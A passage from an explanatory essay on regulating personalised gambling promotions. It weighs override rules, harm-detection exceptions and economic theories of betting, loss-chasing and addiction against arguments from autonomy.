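Keith Whyte, who used to direct the National Council on Problem Gambling and now advises both non-profits and betting companies, told ProPublica that this could discourage people from using deposit limits. Customers might feel that setting one marked them as problem gamblers. The risk is probably small for a two-day pause, which would barely affect a customer who is only budgeting. It would be more serious if setting a single limit stopped promotions for months.

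An override protects only flagged customers. Ohio's rule would not apply if the customer in the example had not set a limit, and a $900 loss is far below New Jersey's thresholds. A model that identifies three-quarters of problem gamblers would still leave the rest eligible for every promotion. An operator that sets its own threshold, as in Britain, can miss many more.

But an override is the easiest of the three to audit. The regulator can match the times of flags against the times of messages, and any promotion sent during a stop is a breach. It can also check whether the threshold is too high by counting how many self-excluded customers the operator had flagged beforehand. If the operator had flagged only 10% of them, it is missing most of the people it should be finding.

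The override gives the most protection to people already showing signs of harm and interferes least with everyone else, so it is the best place to start, provided the regulator sets the minimum threshold. A ban on personalised offers would add some protection for people the model misses.

### Whether a broad ban would stop harm detection

The industry's best argument against broad bans is that operators use the same technology to protect customers. FanDuel says it uses machine learning to identify harmful behaviour, according to This Week in Gambling's *Massachusetts Sportsbooks Using AI Promotions?*. Without an exception, a law that stopped companies from using AI to track an individual's bets would also stop them from using it to detect when someone starts chasing losses.

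New York's proposal has a less obvious version of the same problem. It would restrict automated tools that tailor messages and betting limits, including tools that send warnings to customers with high risk scores or reduce their maximum bets. The commission presumably doesn't want to prevent either, since its other proposal requires operators to look for people at risk.

Legislators can fix these problems by changing the wording of a ban. Massachusetts already restricts the use of customer data to encourage betting while requiring operators to analyse it for signs of harm.

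The exception needs careful wording. If a law bans software from choosing who gets an offer but lets it decide who should not, an operator could offer a bonus to all its customers, then withhold it from everyone with a below-average elasticity score. That would leave the same people DraftKings' model would have chosen. The law should therefore allow software to withhold an offer only because of a sign of harm, and require the operator to record which sign.

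Operators might also spend less on data analysis if they could not use it to sell. That would probably not weaken harm detection much, since a simple method worked almost as well as an advanced one in the PlayNow study.

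## What betting records show about what bettors want

Laws that restrict personalised offers assume that some customers would be better off without them. An operator can object that nobody has to accept an offer, and that a company serves its customers by giving them more of what they choose. Whether this serves them depends on why people make bets that lose money on average.

Economists usually start with expected utility, a theory of how a consistent person chooses between risks. For each option, the person rates how good each possible result would be, multiplies each rating by the chance of that result, and adds these up. They then pick the option with the highest total. An extra $10 is usually worth less to people the more money they have, so losing $10 hurts slightly more than winning $10 helps. This makes a coin toss for $10 a bad deal, and a worse one if the house pays only $9 for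 a win. Someone who felt this way and cared only about money would never place a bet with a house edge.

People may bet because they enjoy it, like risk, misjudge their chances or fail to control themselves. An operator's records show the bet but not the reason for it.

The simplest explanation is that people bet because they enjoy it. At the British margin of 8.7%, a $20 sports bet costs $1.74 on average, a low price for making two hours of football more exciting. In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025), a field experiment with frequent bettors, more than 80% of participants agreed that betting made games more enjoyable to watch. Brown and colleagues also quote David Forman of the American Gaming Association, an industry group, who said of sports betting, "It is not an investment, it's an entertainment option."

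### Long shots and small chances

In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that at low levels of wealth people value each extra dollar less than the one before, but that over a higher range they value each one more, because the money could lift them into a different way of life.

Suppose a $10 ticket gives a one in 40,000 chance of winning $300,000. The average winnings are $7.50, so the house edge is 25%. The ticket is still a sensible purchase if the buyer values the prize at more than 40,000 times what they would lose by giving up $10, and they may if it would let them leave a job they hate and buy a home.

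This explanation fits lotteries and long-odds parlays much better than slots or even-money bets, since winning $10 doesn't change how anyone lives. It also implies, as Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952, that people of middling wealth should gladly stake large sums at fair odds for a chance to become rich, but few do.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose in experiments. People judge results as gains or losses from a starting point, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also give too much weight to small chances of extreme results, which makes lottery tickets and insurance attractive.

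Bettors can overweight a small chance even when they know the odds. A bettor may know that a parlay wins one time in 100 and still feel drawn to it. Economists have no agreed way to decide whether that attraction is a taste, like a liking for horror films, or an error, and the operator's revenue is the same either way.

### How a plan to stop can fail

The economist Nicholas Barberis used prospect theory in 2012 to show how someone could enter a casino with a sensible plan and then abandon it. A simplified version of his model uses only three bets, each with an equal chance of winning or losing $10. The customer in this version feels losses 1.5 times as strongly as gains, so losing $10 feels as bad as winning $15 feels good. The customer also treats a 50% chance as if it were 35%.

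The customer would refuse a single bet, because its value is negative:

0.35 × 10 − 0.35 × 15 = −1.75

But the customer could plan to bet up to three times and leave after the first loss. This plan limits the possible loss to $10 and keeps a small chance of winning $30, a chance the customer overweights.

| Result of the plan | True chance | Weight the customer gives it | How it feels | Contribution |
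|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win all three bets: +$30 | 12.5% | 21% | +30 | +6.30 |
| Win two, then lose: +$10 | 12.5% | 6% | +10 | +0.60 |
| Win one, then lose: $0 | 25% | any | 0 | 0 |
| Lose the first bet: −$10 | 50% | 35% | −15 | −5.25 |
| Total | | | | +1.65 |

The total is positive, so the customer starts to gamble. Half the time, they lose the first bet. The plan is to leave, but leaving now means a certain loss of $10, which feels like −15. One more bet would either bring the customer back to zero or double the loss to $20, which feels like −30. The value of betting again is:

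0.35 × (−30) = −10.50

That is better than −15, so the customer stays. The odds are the same as before, and the customer has learned nothing new about them. But the $10 loss, which was only a possibility when they made the plan, is now certain, so it counts in full, and the next bet could erase it.

Both decisions stay the same even if a winning bet pays only $9, which gives the house a 5% edge. The weights in the example are more distorted than most people's. With less distorted weights, the plan becomes attractive only if the visit includes many more bets.

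Barberis distinguished customers who foresee this change of mind from those who don't. A customer who foresees it might stay out of the casino, or go in with little cash and leave the bank card at home. On a betting app, a $10 deposit limit would have much the same effect, because the first loss would empty the account. Such a customer wants to gamble but also wants to be stopped from chasing losses.

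The model cannot describe everyone. In the earlier study of bwin customers, people bet less on average in the week after a loss. This doesn't contradict Barberis, whose model covers a single visit, but it suggests that many customers do stop. The model is useful because it shows that people can chase losses even when they know the odds, and that a customer's later bets can conflict with their plan even when both follow from the same tastes.

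### What bettors expect to win

A person who overestimates their winnings may accept a bet they would otherwise refuse. Brown and colleagues measured this overestimation in 444 Americans who bet on sport at least once a week. Participants linked their betting accounts to the study, and the researchers compared their predictions with their actual results.

On average, participants expected to break even over the next 30 days, but they lost 7.5 cents for every dollar they bet. About 9% were too pessimistic, while 10% overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar. Parlay bettors were much more overoptimistic than others.

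Showing participants their past results didn't help. They already had a fairly accurate idea, on average, of how they had done, but they expected to do better in future.

To measure self-control, the researchers offered participants a bonus of about two cents for every dollar they cut from their betting, and asked them to choose between this bonus and various fixed payments. Participants who expected to bet more than they wanted to would value the bonus as an incentive to bet less, as well as for the money. Participants valued the bonus 12% more than they would have with perfect self-control.

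Measured in money, this problem was much smaller than overoptimism. The participants were better educated than typical weekly bettors and gave less biased answers to simpler questions, so both problems may be worse among other bettors.

Brown and colleagues estimated that the ideal tax to correct for both biases would be about five cents per dollar bet and would reduce betting by 31%. By this rough measure, more than two-thirds of betting would continue if the biases were corrected, which supports the industry's claim that people mostly pay for entertainment. But a uniform tax would produce only about half the benefit of a policy fitted to each person, because some bettors make no mistake and others make large ones. Because bettors differ this much, the average result is a poor defence of a system that chooses offers for each customer individually.

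### Two theories of addiction

Heavy gambling may look like proof of lost control, but the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict could be fully rational. In their theory, past consumption builds up a stock that fades with time:

next period's stock = (1 − rate of fading) × current stock + current consumption

In Becker and Murphy's theory, the more a person has consumed in the past, the more attractive further consumption becomes. If the habit is harmful, past consumption also leaves the person worse off overall. Someone who has played slots every evening for a month may therefore feel worse than before they started and yet gain more from playing tonight. Under the theory, they foresaw this and judged the early pleasure worth it.

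Bernheim and Rangel (2005) acknowledge in *From neuroscience to public policy* that users of addictive substances cut back when they expect prices to rise. This is hard to explain if addicts never think ahead.

Records of past gambling cannot show whether a gambler is rational in this sense. *Empirical Analysis of Individual Level Casino Gambling Behavior* tests for addiction in a panel of casino customers using the standard economic definition, under which a person is addicted if past consumption makes them consume more now. Both a rational addict and a person who is desperate to stop could meet that definition.

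Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, proposed a different theory, which assumes that addicts' use is often a mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger mistaken use, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it.

In this account, the brain has a fast system that learns which actions bring quick rewards, and a slower one that can reason about consequences and override it. An addictive substance interferes with the fast system, so that it overestimates how rewarding the substance will be. Stress, a familiar place or a small taste can later trigger use that the person considers a mistake even at the time. At other times, the same person may use the substance after sensible thought.

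In gambling, a phone notification or a free bet could be a cue. Under this theory, a bet that follows a cue would be weaker evidence of what the customer wants than a bet they had planned that morning. Bernheim and Rangel support limits on advertising that acts as a cue. In the Australian trial, bettors who opted out of marketing reported much less harm, which is consistent with the theory.

The theory is less certain when extended to gambling, because no outside chemical acts on a slots player's brain. But psychiatrists now class gambling disorder with drug and alcohol disorders, partly because the urges seem to involve similar brain pathways. That makes the theory plausible for people with the disorder, but not for everyone who responds to a free bet.

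### What a system trained on bets would find

If an operator trained software to choose whatever makes customers bet more, the software would work the same way whichever theory was right, but customers would fare very differently.

| Reason for betting | What the software would tend to find | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Games and matches the customer likes | Usually good |
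| A large win would change their life (Friedman and Savage) | Bets with rare, very large prizes | Good by the customer's own judgement |
| Small chances loom large (prospect theory) | Long-odds bets, and moments when the customer is losing | Disputed, and bad if the customer had planned to stop |
| Overestimating winnings | Parlays, and people who think they have an edge | Worse than the customer expects |
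| Rational addiction (Becker and Murphy) | Offers that build a habit early | Good, if the customer really foresaw the habit |
| Cue-triggered mistakes (Bernheim and Rangel) | Messages and times of day that set off an urge | Bad when the cue triggers a mistake |

Most customers probably bet for more than one of these reasons, and software that maximises betting will appeal to whichever reason produces the most bets, even if it is a bad one. If a message that sets off an urge produces $50 in extra bets and a better match preview produces $30, the software will send the message. An uplift model like DraftKings' would likewise favour the customers who respond most, whatever their reason.

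### Why longer sessions are ambiguous

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why collecting more data may not solve this, even for a company that sincerely wants its users to be happy. It compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

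Their model is about social media, but it also fits a session on slots. Each user has two sides. An impulsive side, which they call system 1, continues whenever the last item appealed to it. A thoughtful side, system 2, decides only when system 1 is not engaged, and the model treats its wishes as the user's real interests. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful side while it is still interested.
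- *W* is what the user gives up by staying for another item. For a slots player, this could include the expected loss as well as the time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful side is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the thoughtful side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. The second lasts until the impulsive side lets go, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items. The user gains *v* − *W* from each item in the first phase and loses *W* on each item in the second. On average, therefore:

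session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1, and an operator tries four versions of a slots game:

| Version | *q* | *p* | Average spins | Net benefit to the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More satisfying | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| As compulsive as the player will tolerate | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

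The second and third versions both double the length of the session, but one doubles the player's benefit and the other halves it. Recording a million sessions instead of a thousand would only measure the ten spins more precisely. A randomised test would correctly show that each version caused people to play longer, but not whether they were better off.

An operator that maximised session length would choose the fourth version, from which the player gains nothing. If the game became any more compulsive, the player would expect opening the app to leave them worse off, and would stay away. The operator would see play increase steadily until the player suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to an addict going "cold turkey", and some self-exclusions may happen the same way.

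The model is deliberately simple, and operators have much more data than the length of a session. But even the Canadian and Australian harm models needed self-exclusions or survey answers to identify which betting patterns were signs of harm.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to get such evidence. A platform can ask people how they feel about the time they spent. The Australian researchers found that a similar question, about satisfaction, helped to predict gambling problems. The platform can also count how many people choose to come back, since a change that lengthens sessions but drives people away is probably bad for them. Finally, it can insert a break to give people who have been playing on impulse a chance to leave. Those who are enjoying the game will usually carry on afterwards.

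A betting company could easily run the last of these tests by pausing a random sample of slots sessions for a few minutes. If many more customers left during one game's pauses than during another's, that would suggest the first game was keeping people playing when they wanted to stop. The test would miss people whose urge to play outlasts the pause.

### How much weight a limit deserves

When customers set deposit limits or self-exclude, they provide evidence that their bets don't always reflect what they want. Economists call these measures commitment devices because they restrict a person's own later choices. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a textbook consumer can never gain by removing an option, since they could just not take it. Someone who gives something up to remove an option must expect to choose badly later.

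There are good reasons to give such a decision more weight than a bet. People can make it when they are calm, and it usually covers weeks or months instead of the next few seconds. Customers who self-exclude also do so despite the operator's promotions, which encourage them to keep betting.

The lack of a limit is much weaker evidence. Many participants who recognised their self-control problems still chose not to restrict their betting. According to Brown and colleagues, survey answers suggested that these participants wanted to stay flexible because they were unsure how much they would want to bet. Someone may reasonably refuse a limit because a big tournament is coming and still bet too much at other times.

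In the experiment, voluntary limits partly made up for poor self-control among the bettors who used them. Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, calls voluntary limits largely ineffective, which is a little harsher than the results support but fair as a judgement on relying on limits alone.

Even people who want to stop altogether may show little sign of it in their behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel cite figures showing that in 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% stopped for more than three months. A tobacco company looking only at sales would have concluded that nearly all of them wanted to keep smoking.

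Still, an earlier decision is not always wiser than a later one. A person may self-exclude out of guilt after one bad night, or accept a low limit because a website suggested it, as many customers in the Åland trial probably did. Some people who later raise or remove a limit have changed their minds for good reasons, and others are chasing losses.

An operator cannot always tell whether a customer no longer wants a limit or still needs it. Enforcing an unwanted limit usually does less harm, because the customer misses some bets and can raise the limit after a delay, whereas a customer allowed to break a limit they still need may lose money they cannot get back. This justifies making limits quick to lower and slow to raise, and giving the most weight to requests that a customer makes away from play and repeats over time.

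Operators could train their software to avoid offers that customers later regret, using self-exclusions and lowered limits as signs of regret. This would be better than training it on revenue alone, but a company could also lower the number of self-exclusions by hiding the button. Regulators would have to make sure the tools stayed easy to find and check the results against surveys.

### The argument from autonomy

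The strongest objection to all this is that adults have the right to decide for themselves. In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. On this view, adults are entitled to spend their wages on slots, whether or not an economist thinks it is good for them. Betfair's barrister relied on a similar principle in the Ashton case.

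Even if a gambler chooses badly, outsiders know much less about what the gambler cares about. They may also mistake their own values for the gambler's interests. A cautious outsider may see only that someone lost $5,000 in a year, and not the hundred exciting evenings with friends that the gambler remembers.

Brown and colleagues assume that people's long-run preferences represent their true interests, and acknowledge that other economists dispute this. Someone who always followed their long-run plans might save diligently and eat healthily but have a rather dull life. People's impulses are also part of who they are, and their considered judgments can be wrong, for instance because they are ashamed of harmless pleasures.

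Most people who gamble do not have a gambling problem, and a company that questions their judgement is disrespectful because it treats them as incompetent. If their mistakes were enough to justify interference, governments could also interfere with mountaineering, expensive weddings and many other choices.

These are good reasons not to ban betting, and not to close accounts because of a model whose flags are mostly wrong. They are much weaker as a defence of personalised promotions. Respecting customers' autonomy means leaving them free to bet, but it doesn't entitle a company to study their habits and time offers for when they will be hardest to refuse. Under a rule against such offers, anyone could still bet on any game or match.

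The usual argument for leaving adults alone also depends on conditions that betting often does not meet. In *The Online Sports Betting Backlash*, Ramamurti describes the general American approach as letting people do what they want if they have complete and accurate information and hurt nobody else. He notes that consumer protection makes exceptions for some financial products, such as payday loans. Bettors who expect to break even lack accurate information, and a gambler's losses can badly hurt their family.

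People who value autonomy would prefer to correct bettors' excessive optimism and then let them choose. That is the right thing to try first, but in the experiment, showing people their own results did not make them less optimistic. Better information might still work, for example if an app showed the expected cost of each bet before the customer placed it. Until someone finds a version that works, a company cannot assume that its customers have accepted a cost they don't know about.

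Respect for customers' autonomy is also a reason to support self-exclusion and limits, which operators find inconvenient. Someone who self-excludes is making a choice about their own life, and a company disregards that choice when it tries to win them back. It does the same when it sends a promotion to a customer who set a limit half an hour earlier.

The hardest case is a customer who knows the odds, has thought about it away from the app, and calmly says they want to keep gambling even though it is costing them a great deal. They may be a rational addict, as described in Becker and Murphy's theory, or they may be deceiving themselves, and nobody else can be sure which. If they harm no one else, they have a strong claim to be left alone. The operator can respect that claim by taking their bets, without sending them a bonus.
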